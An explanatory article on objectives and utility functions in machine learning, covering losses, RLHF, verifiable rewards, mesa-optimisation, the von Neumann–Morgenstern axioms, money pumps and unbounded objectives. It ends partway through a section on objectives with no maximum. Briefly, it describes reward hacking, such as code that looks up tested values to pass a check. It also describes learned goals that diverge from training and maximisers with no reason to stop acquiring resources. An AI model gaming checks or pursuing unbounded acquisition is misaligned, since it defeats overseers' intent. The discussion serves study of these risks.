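# Utility functions as machine learning objectives, and what goes wrong when an objective has no achievable maximum

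## What learning systems are built to optimise

In machine learning, an objective function is a formula that scores a system's performance as a single number. Engineers choose the formula, and a computer then searches for the version of the system with the best score. Economists and philosophers use a similar idea, the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes according to an agent's preferences. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, use both ideas. One of their older worries is an agent whose score has no maximum, so that it could always do better, however well it has done.

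Objectives matter in machine learning because most useful behaviour is too complicated to write out as rules. Instead, people write an objective, and a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the system's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has billions of them.

An objective is usually called a loss when smaller values are better, and most losses measure error on data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains that the difference between a loss and any other objective is mostly convention, because optimisation algorithms traditionally minimise, and anyone who wants to maximise an objective can flip its sign.

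### One step of training

Suppose a model is used to predict how many paperclips a length of wire will make. It has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x clips for x metres of wire. It has one past measurement to learn from, in which 2 metres made 20 clips.

If w starts at 4, the model predicts 8 clips, 12 too few, and a loss equal to the square of the error is 144. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. Here it is 2 × (prediction − truth) × x, or 2 × (−12) × 2 = −48. The gradient is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. The algorithm raises w by the size of the gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 4 to 8.8, the model predicts 17.6 clips, and the loss falls to 5.76. A second round takes w to 9.76 and the loss to about 0.23.

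Training mostly consists of repeating that loop of scoring, computing the gradient and adjusting the parameters. A language model's training uses the same loop, with billions of parameters and a large batch of examples at every step. In the wire example, the loss is lowest at w = 10, where the loss and the gradient are both zero, so the algorithm stops changing w.

Dive into Deep Learning separates the goal of optimisation, which is to reduce error on the training data, from the goal of deep learning, which is to find a model that works on new data. A low training loss is only a means to the second goal. If the cutting machine jammed on the day of that one measurement, w = 10 fits the measurement perfectly but will mispredict every day after.

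### Reward, return, policy and utility

Many tasks have no list of right answers. Reinforcement learning handles these by letting a system act and scoring the results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is the score for that step, which is 1 if the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and a reasonable one here would be "heater on below 70°, off otherwise". Training starts from a more or less random policy, under which the temperature swings wildly, and shifts it towards actions that earned more reward. Many policies give a probability for each action rather than a fixed choice, which will matter for language models.

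Rewards arrive one step at a time, so something has to add them up. The total is the return, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so it pays to hurry. The discount has a second job, which is to keep the sum finite when a task never ends. A thermostat that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Set γ to 1 and the same thermostat's total grows without limit. (This only works if the individual rewards have a bound of their own. For tasks without an end Murphy also gives an alternative, which is to use the average reward in place of the sum.)

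Murphy describes choosing a policy to maximise its expected sum of rewards as an instance of an older idea, the principle of maximum expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value. Such a function exists if the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Reward and utility overlap a good deal, but a designer chooses a reward and uses it in training, whereas a utility function describes preferences and can do so accurately even if nothing inside the agent computes it.

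The designer wants the person who lives in the room to be comfortable, but the sensor measures the temperature of the air next to it. Comfort is the intended objective, and the sensor reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that the system optimises because nobody can measure comfort directly. A better reading usually means a more comfortable person, but not always.

### The objectives behind a language model

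A language model is a policy over text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it on several objectives in turn.

The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of documents and a loss called cross-entropy. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

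or, in words, the sum over all positions of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take a document that begins "The capital of the United States is" and continues with "Washington". If the model gave "Washington" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would add 0.69.

This formula does not measure whether text is true or helpful. In Lambert's example, a model fresh from pretraining might well continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which uses the same loss on examples of questions with good answers but applies it only to the answer tokens.

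The next stage tries to capture what people like. For most requests no one can write a formula for a good answer, but people find it fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, which is usually a language model that they have converted to give a single score r for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

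P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). When the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same, as Lambert points out. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and no point on the scale marks an answer as good enough. The data are also relative, since the "chosen" answer in a pair was only better than the other one and need not be correct.

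Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The set-up is simpler than the thermostat's: the prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as one action, the reward comes once at the end, and there is normally no discounting. But the reward model is a proxy, as Lambert says outright, and it learned from a limited set of answers. To stop the policy from wandering off into text that the reward model scores highly for bad reasons, developers subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model that the process started from. The objective becomes

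average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P has drifted from another, Q. It equals the sum over all possible answers y of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)), and it is zero when the two are identical. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

As a toy example of what the penalty does, suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each with probability 0.5, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the first answer every time. With β = 1, that policy gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a net 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 from leaving the model unchanged. The best policy under the penalty, which both Lambert and Murphy derive, multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and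 rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In this example, it gives the first answer 73% of the time, for a net 0.62. Somebody has to choose β, and lowering it to 0.1 weakens the penalty enough that the best policy gives the first answer more than 99.99% of the time.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe went into ChatGPT, followed this sequence with amounts of data that now look modest. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

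For some tasks, a computer can check the answer without a model of human preferences. Developers call training on these tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the model's program on known cases. A function that should return Fibonacci numbers earns 1 if it gives 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. During training, the model answers each question several times, and developers adjust it to make the correct answers more likely. They repeat the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. If the model always or never gets a question right, its answers all score the same and comparing them teaches it nothing, so many developers keep only the questions it solves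 between 20% and 80% of the time.

A check like this probably matches what the developers want more closely than a reward model does. Lambert reports that these rewards are less prone to over-optimisation, the point where pushing a proxy higher stops helping and begins to hurt, and that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty for that reason. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) nonetheless classes rule-based checks as proxy rewards, alongside trained reward models and the use of another language model as judge. That seems right, because in the Fibonacci example a program that merely looked up the three tested values would also earn a 1.

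Recent training recipes use more of these objectives, so describing what a model was trained to optimise means listing several. Several developers in 2026 first train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the final model produces. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

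### Trained for, told to, and pursuing

The formulas above belong to the training process, and developers may train a system to get a high score without the system itself wanting one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the usual citation for this difference, separates what a system is optimised for from what it optimises, if it optimises anything. Its simplest example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, though the cap itself searches for nothing. Image classifiers are generally similar, since training selects them for low error but they do not themselves search for ways to reduce it.

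By an optimiser Hubinger and colleagues mean a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Learning algorithms fit the definition, since they search through parameter settings. So do planners, which search through courses of action, and a planner brings in a second kind of objective, one that somebody supplies at run time. A chess program that looks many moves ahead and picks the most promising line is a planner in this sense. Here the objective really does steer each decision. Swap it for another and the same program will start choosing differently at once, with no retraining. (Murphy describes a halfway case, the goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as part of its input but acts on it through learned parameters, so it need not do any searching when it acts.)

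The third possibility is that training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the base objective and the network's own the mesa-objective, from the Greek for "below". The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, not something a programmer wrote, and it may differ from the base objective in ways that training never exposed. Their example is an agent that learns to run mazes for a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, and the scores provide no basis for selecting one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two agents would behave differently. The training objective no longer affects what they do at that point,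 because a finished network's output depends only on its parameters and its input.

The example people tend to remember is human evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people, some of whom decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, reasonably, do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also assume that internal search is enough to make a system pursue a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

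An argument about how a system that maximises a given formula will behave applies directly to a planner with that formula built in. Applying it to a trained network requires the further premise that training produced something like such a planner, aimed at something like that formula. For example, a chatbot told to "make as many paperclips as possible" receives the instruction as a string of tokens. In the ordinary set-up, no component counts paperclips and feeds the total back to the model, so whether it behaves like a maximiser depends on how training shaped its responses to such instructions.

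### The paperclip factory

Paperclips are the stock example in this area, and a convenient one because they are easy to count and most people care little about them. In this example, an agent runs a paperclip factory. It orders wire, sets the speed of the machines and decides when to stop them. It can forecast, imperfectly, the number of paperclips, n, that each plan will leave in the warehouse. The agent is a planner in the sense above, so it scores the plans with whatever objective its owner has supplied and carries out the one with the highest expected score.

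An owner who needs about a thousand clips for an order could write that objective in several ways without much thought. The count objective scores n clips as n. The threshold objective gives 1 if n is at least 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The target objective is −(n − 1,000)², the negative of the squared distance from 1,000.

| Clips in stock (n) | Count | Threshold | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000,000 |
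| 999 | 999 | 0 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 1 | −1 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | −1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | −998,001,000,000 |

All three objectives rank 1,000 clips above none, but they differ on almost everything else, including risk. For example, an agent might have to choose between a guaranteed 1,000 clips and a gamble with even odds of 0 or 2,000. Under the count objective, the two options have equal value, and the agent takes the gamble if the prize rises to 2,002. Under the threshold objective, the guaranteed option is worth 1 and the gamble 0.5. Under the target objective, the guaranteed option scores 0, the maximum, and the gamble scores minus a million.

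The three scores also change differently when the agent makes one clip more than a thousand. The extra clip leaves the threshold score unchanged, lowers the target score, and adds 1 to the count, as the first clip did. The millionth clip also adds 1, so an agent scored by the count can keep raising its score long after the owner's order has shipped.

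## Why goals are written as a single number

Each of the owner's three formulas turns a stock of clips into one number. The owner could instead have given the agent a ranked list of outcomes, or separate scores for output and safety. The usual argument for a single number rests on a theorem about choice under uncertainty that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

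Suppose a business owner would rather ship an order on time than a week late, and a week late than not at all. This ranking is enough to choose between any two certain outcomes, but not between certainly shipping late and a gamble with even odds of shipping on time or not at all. That choice depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one ranked above it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered those amounts from preferences between gambles.

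### Four axioms and a theorem

A gamble here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A sure outcome is a gamble with a probability of 1.) The theorem concerns agents whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, which decision theorists call axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
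- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both A and B does not change which of them the agent prefers.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it with a coin toss. Suppose a coin has already been tossed, but you haven't seen the result. If it landed heads, you will get C whatever you choose. If it landed tails, you will get A or B, according to your choice. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so you should choose between A and B as you would if there were no coin.

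The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where the x's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities.

To build the factory owner's utility function, we can assign a utility of 1 to on-time delivery and 0 to no delivery. We then offer the owner a choice between a guaranteed late delivery and a gamble that gives on-time delivery with probability p and no delivery otherwise. Suppose the owner takes the gamble at p = 0.95 but prefers the late delivery at p = 0.5. By continuity, the owner is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 0.8, late delivery has a utility of 0.8.

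With those three numbers the owner can compare suppliers of wire. The first supplier offers a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of late delivery, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. The second offers a 95% chance of on-time delivery and a 5% chance of nothing, so its expected utility is 0.95, which is slightly better. The axioms imply the same ranking. The owner considers a late delivery as good as an 80% chance of on-time delivery, so the independence axiom allows that 80% chance to replace the late delivery in the first supplier's gamble. The gamble then amounts to a 94% chance of on-time delivery and a 6% chance of nothing, which is worse than the second supplier's 95% chance. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that proofs of the theorem build the utility function in the same way.

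The 1 and the 0 at the start were arbitrary. If the owner had started from 100 and −50, late delivery would have scored 70 and the suppliers 91 and 92.5, with the second still ahead. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. The ratios between gaps are the same on every scale, so the gap between on-time and late delivery is always a quarter of the gap between late delivery and nothing. But a utility of 0 has no special meaning, and neither does one outcome having "twice the utility" of another.

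### What the theorem leaves open

The owner's function came from the owner's preferences. A different owner who would rather have no clips than late ones could also satisfy the axioms, and so could an agent that wanted as few clips as possible. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose which utility function to write.

It does not put a ceiling on utility either. The count objective rises forever and the threshold objective stops at 1, and an agent with either of them satisfies all four axioms, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. (Utilities without a ceiling cause trouble when the possible outcomes are infinite in number, as the next section explains.)

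The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to relate preferences and utility. One can treat preferences as basic and derive the numbers from them, or treat the numbers as basic and let them determine what to prefer. Engineers who write an objective usually do the second. An agent that maximises the expected value of that objective will automatically have orderly preferences, but those preferences may not match the engineers'. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes this point about language models, which can satisfy the axioms of rationality while pursuing misaligned objectives.

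### From utility to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption than the theorem supports. Its agents maximise a sum of rewards, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, and every goal is a sum of rewards, then anyone who solved reinforcement learning would have solved AI.

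Applied to whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, the four axioms yield one utility per history. One can always split that utility into steps by setting each step's reward to the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But the formula for the reward may need to depend on the entire past. In practice, people use Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step, and the four axioms alone don't guarantee that rewards of this kind can express the utility.

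Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of gambles, and it is easiest to follow without discounting (γ = 1). Suppose the factory may have to stop for a day's servicing, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings the servicing followed by a good day of 1,000 clips, and tails brings a poor day of 100 clips at once. In the second, heads brings the servicing followed by the poor day, and tails brings the good day at once. Both tosses give an even chance of each kind of day and an even chance of the servicing, differing only in which day the servicing delays. An agent that satisfies the condition with γ = 1 is indifferent between them.

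An agent in a hurry would prefer the second toss. The general condition allows for that as long as the hurry is regular, which means that putting a given step first shrinks the agent's preference between any two futures by the same factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms and this fifth one if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

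u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

The discount here can differ from one kind of step to another, whereas the thermostat's in the last section was always 0.99.

A plain, undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger condition than memorylessness, which means that the past never changes how an agent ranks the futures open to it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh showed that memorylessness gives every step both a reward and a multiplier on the value of everything that comes after. Suppose a mild starter is worth 2, and a spicy one is worth 3 but halves your enjoyment of whatever follows. Pudding is worth 4 and a biscuit 1. Your preferences are memoryless because you would rather have the pudding after either starter. But the best starter depends on what comes next. With pudding, the mild starter gives a total of 6 and the spicy one 5. With a biscuit, the mild starter gives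 3 and the spicy one 3.5.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remove the multiplier by adding an axiom called additivity, which in effect lets an agent optimise each part of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed. The diner described above violates this axiom. Bowling and colleagues later proved that additivity, together with the original four axioms, is the γ = 1 case of their own condition.

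Some goals depend only on the final state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, in contrast to gymnastics, where how the athlete moves matters. When only the final state matters, the reward for a step is the score of the new state minus the score of the old one. All three of the factory's objectives fit this pattern if the agent can see the current stock. Under the target objective, going from 0 clips to 1,000 earns a total of one million, and making one more clip reduces that total by 1. A sum of rewards can therefore describe both goals that are eventually finished and goals that never are.

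### Goals that a reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward captures, such as telling a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

A small example shows why a Markov reward cannot express some goals. A machine runs a morning shift and an evening shift, each either slow or fast, and its owner wants the two speeds to match but does not care which speed it is. A Markov reward can depend only on the current shift and its speed, so there are four numbers to choose: a for a slow morning, b for a fast morning, c for a slow evening and d for a fast evening. The matching policies earn a + c and b + d, and the mismatched policies earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the matching policies cannot both earn more than the mismatched ones, whatever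 the numbers are. Rewarding slowness on both shifts, for instance, makes slow–slow the best policy but fast–fast the worst. Discounting the evening does not help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

The goal of going the same speed in the morning and evening breaks the fifth axiom, because the value of a slow evening depends on what happened in the morning. This is easy to fix by letting the agent observe the morning's speed in the evening and giving a reward of 1 if the two speeds match. The goals a reward can express therefore depend on the information available to its formula.

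Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly all the settings they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. The proportion of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

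Strict limits are harder to repair. Suppose the owner wants as many clips as possible, provided that the chance of a fire stays at or below 1%. Plan A makes 500 clips with no risk and plan B makes 1,000 with a 2% risk, so the owner chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the factory opens at all. B then carries a 1% risk and makes 500 clips on average, while A makes 250, so the owner switches to B. Independence forbids this reversal, because the coin toss mixes both plans with the same third option, a closed factory. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints, which engineers often use for safety, can violate both independence and continuity.

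Someone who accepts the axioms would tell the owner to assign a penalty to fires instead. With a penalty of 30,000 clips per fire, plan B is worth 1,000 − 600 = 400, and plan A scores higher with or without the coin. This makes the owner consistent, but it also removes the limit. A plan with the same 2% risk and 1,101 clips scores 501 and beats plan A. Under the count objective, a large enough output outweighs any risk of fire, even a certain fire.

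### Money pumps

The best-known defence of the axioms is that agents who break them can lose money for nothing. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an example set in 1955, involving a corrupt dean and a professor who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more. The professor prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the professor has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

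A professor who knew the dean's plan in advance would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts this and redesigns the pump so that it relies on the professor's foresight. The dean now starts by offering to go away for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer, the professor would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the professor would choose the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. The professor prefers the full professorship even at that price, and pays.

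Gustafsson objects that if the professor resolves to refuse every offer, he or she will still prefer the assistant post when the last offer comes, so keeping to the plan means choosing against a current preference. If making the plan has changed that preference, then the professor has escaped by giving up the cyclic preferences, which is what the argument supports doing.

Violations of the independence axiom are easier to sympathize with. Many people would take $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, but would also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and no utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, the first choice implies that $3 million has a utility below 2, and the second implies that it is above 2. Caution alone is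 compatible with the axioms. Someone for whom $3 million has a utility of 1.5 would choose the safer option both times. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses the paradox to argue that writing a goal as a reward excludes some reasonable attitudes to risk.

Gustafsson replies with another money pump. In it, you hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, so your overall chance of winning is one in three. You know that if you reach the toss, someone will offer you a sure $1 million instead, and you will accept. That turns your ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which you like less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. So you pay a fee now to have the offer withdrawn, although you could have kept the original gamble for free by turning the offer down.

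Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents who violate continuity. The example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Such a person would pay the same fixed amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk as a one-in-a-million risk. An exploiter could collect that payment while giving up very little, but would still give up something, and Gustafsson allows that the principle behind this argument may be less compelling than a ban on pure loss. A designer who wants an AI system to treat some catastrophe as worse than any number of gains could reasonably accept this vulnerability.

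### Goods without an exchange rate

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think completeness is a restrictive assumption, even though an agent has to choose something. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast, but anyone who writes a reward function has to score them all on one scale.

Failing to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them, and *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives a test for telling them apart. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but for most people it would not. Philosophers call this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

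A simple money pump for an agent with preferential gaps starts with the agent holding the egg. The agent swaps the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it does not prefer the album to that either. It has now lost a dollar, but its preferences never compelled it to trade. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This blocks the loss, because an agent that has given up the egg then keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent with transitive strict preferences, which knows what trades are coming and plans ahead, can always follow this rule without acting against any preference.

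Gustafsson had anticipated the weakness of the simple version and built a longer one, in which a cautious agent pays at the first offer. That argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, so the agent has no reason to consider the egg once it is gone. Thornley's rule conflicts with this assumption. The dispute is over whether a sensible agent may take account of what it has already refused. The answer matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, in the strength that the theorem needs, also use completeness as a premise.

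Thornley mainly argues against a line of reasoning common in AI safety. Its first premise is that, according to supposed "coherence theorems", any agent without a utility function is liable to choose a plan that is worse for it in some way and better in none. Its second is that advanced AI systems will avoid such plans, and it concludes that they will maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems people cite for the first premise and found none that establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated plans, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

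Thornley is right about the theorems. An agent following the rule does end up acting as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar, which a critic could call a drift towards maximising, but it acts that way only after giving up the egg. If it were offered the same two things without that history, it might take either. One could write a utility function over entire histories that fits even this behaviour, but that would show very little. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that any fixed policy that depends only on the current state maximises some reward, namely one that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and −1 for anything else. A description that fits every such policy does not help predict what a system will do.

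Gustafsson's conclusions are also about what rationality requires, and do not depend on such trades being likely. A prediction about AI systems has to consider how likely the trades are, because training can only remove a weakness that lowers the system's performance during training. A later section covers experiments that test how far today's language models satisfy the axioms.

### When every ranking breaks a principle

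In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that high-stakes systems should avoid a complete ranking. The paper's examples include autonomous weapons, software that assesses defendants' risk of reoffending, and systems that allocate doctors' time, all of which trade some people's welfare against that of others.

The argument comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle on a short, attractive list. The simplest one in Eckersley's paper works roughly as follows. It starts with a million people who all have a very high welfare of 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds a vast number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are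 barely worth living. This makes things no worse, because the original million gain and the newcomers' lives are worth living. The second change gives everyone a welfare of 2, which a principle of aversion to inequality counts as at least as good if there are enough newcomers. The third raises everyone to 3, which is better for every person.

The fourth principle is that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. If the first million people are that population, they are at least as good as the final crowd. But the other three steps imply that the final crowd is better.

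Any objective that ranks all populations has to break one of these principles. Maximising total welfare breaks the last, since enough people with a welfare of 3 outweigh a million at 100, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average welfare breaks the first, because the newcomers pull the average down. Eckersley adds that learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the learned objective is still a complete ranking.

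Eckersley's alternative is to build uncertainty into the objective. One way is to leave some comparisons undecided. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle like this must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Another way is to give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. Any ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so their probabilities of failure must add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 25%, or at least 1/n in a cycle of n steps. A system with such an objective could act when one option is ahead by a set margin and otherwise ask a human. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents of this kind would leave other agents alone unless those agents threatened a wide range of objectives.

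An uncertain objective still violates at least one of the four principles, though it does not consistently violate the same one. The system also has to do something when its objective does not settle which action is best, and Eckersley concedes that none of the options, which include doing nothing and choosing at random, is ideal.

Someone who wants to keep a utility function could average over the uncertainty by giving each ethical theory a weight and maximising the weighted sum of their utilities. But the scale of each theory's utility is as arbitrary as the factory owner's, so somebody has to decide how many units of one theory's utility are worth a unit of another's. Eckersley's example mixes total and average welfare, with weights that look sensible for the present population. If technology later allowed a far larger population, the total could keep growing with the number of people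 while the average did not, and the average would soon have almost no influence on the result.

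## Objectives with no best option

A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected value, but some objectives have no such option. If a population can grow forever, as in Eckersley's example, then under the total-welfare objective, for every future there is a better one with more happy people. The same is true of an objective that counts paperclips, if the number of paperclips can grow forever.

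### Ceilings and best options

Suppose an agent can choose from an endless list of plans that score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. These scores are bounded above, meaning that some number, such as 5, is at least as large as all of them. The smallest such number is called the supremum, and here it is 1. A maximum is a score that some plan reaches and no plan exceeds. This list has no maximum, because no plan scores 1 and every plan is followed by a better one. A list of plans that score 1, 2, 3 and so on also has no maximum, and its scores are not bounded above.

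A ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee a best option, and it isn't required for one either. The count objective has no ceiling, but if the agent's warehouse holds only a million clips, the agent's best plan is to fill the warehouse.

An agent with finitely many options always has one that is at least as good as all the others, and it can find it by comparing options two at a time and keeping the better one. With infinitely many options, the usual guarantee is the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum. For example, if a machine can run at any speed from 0 to 10 and its output equals its speed, the best speed is 10. Without a top speed, the set of options is not bounded, and a faster setting always exists. If the speed must stay below 10, the set is not closed because it excludes its endpoint, and there is always a better speed,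 as 9.99 is better than 9.9. If the machine can run at 10 but jams there, its output drops from almost 10 to 0, so the function is not continuous, and again no speed is best.

"No achievable maximum" can mean two things. In the strict sense, every option open to the system has another that scores higher. The instruction to pick the best option then picks nothing, so the problem is with choice itself. In the practical sense, a best option may exist, but the score keeps rising with added resources throughout the range that the system can reach. Here the instruction works perfectly well. An agent that could get hold of all the wire on Earth has a best plan under the count objective, which is to make all of it into clips. The problem is that the agent has no reason to stop before then. (Some training losses have no minimum in the strict sense, as the next section explains.)

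A real agent has finite memory, wire and time, so it has finitely many plans and one of them must be best. The objection that strict failures therefore occur only in mathematics is mostly right for a factory agent with reliable forecasts. But when the limit is very far away, the best plan may be to go all the way to it, which is the practical problem again. The agent also has to choose according to what it believes is possible, and it may not be certain that the universe is finite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that infinite payoffs are possible as far as anyone knows, given current cosmology. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain, correctly, that it cannot achieve one, but still has to divide its resources between building a utopia and researching infinite payoffs. If it thinks that any chance of an infinite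 payoff outweighs every finite good, it will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and years of failure will not stop it unless they make it completely certain that it cannot succeed.

### Waiting for something better

In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps getting better forever. The puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, is when to drink it. Whatever day you choose, the wine would be better the next day. But if you always wait, you never drink it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

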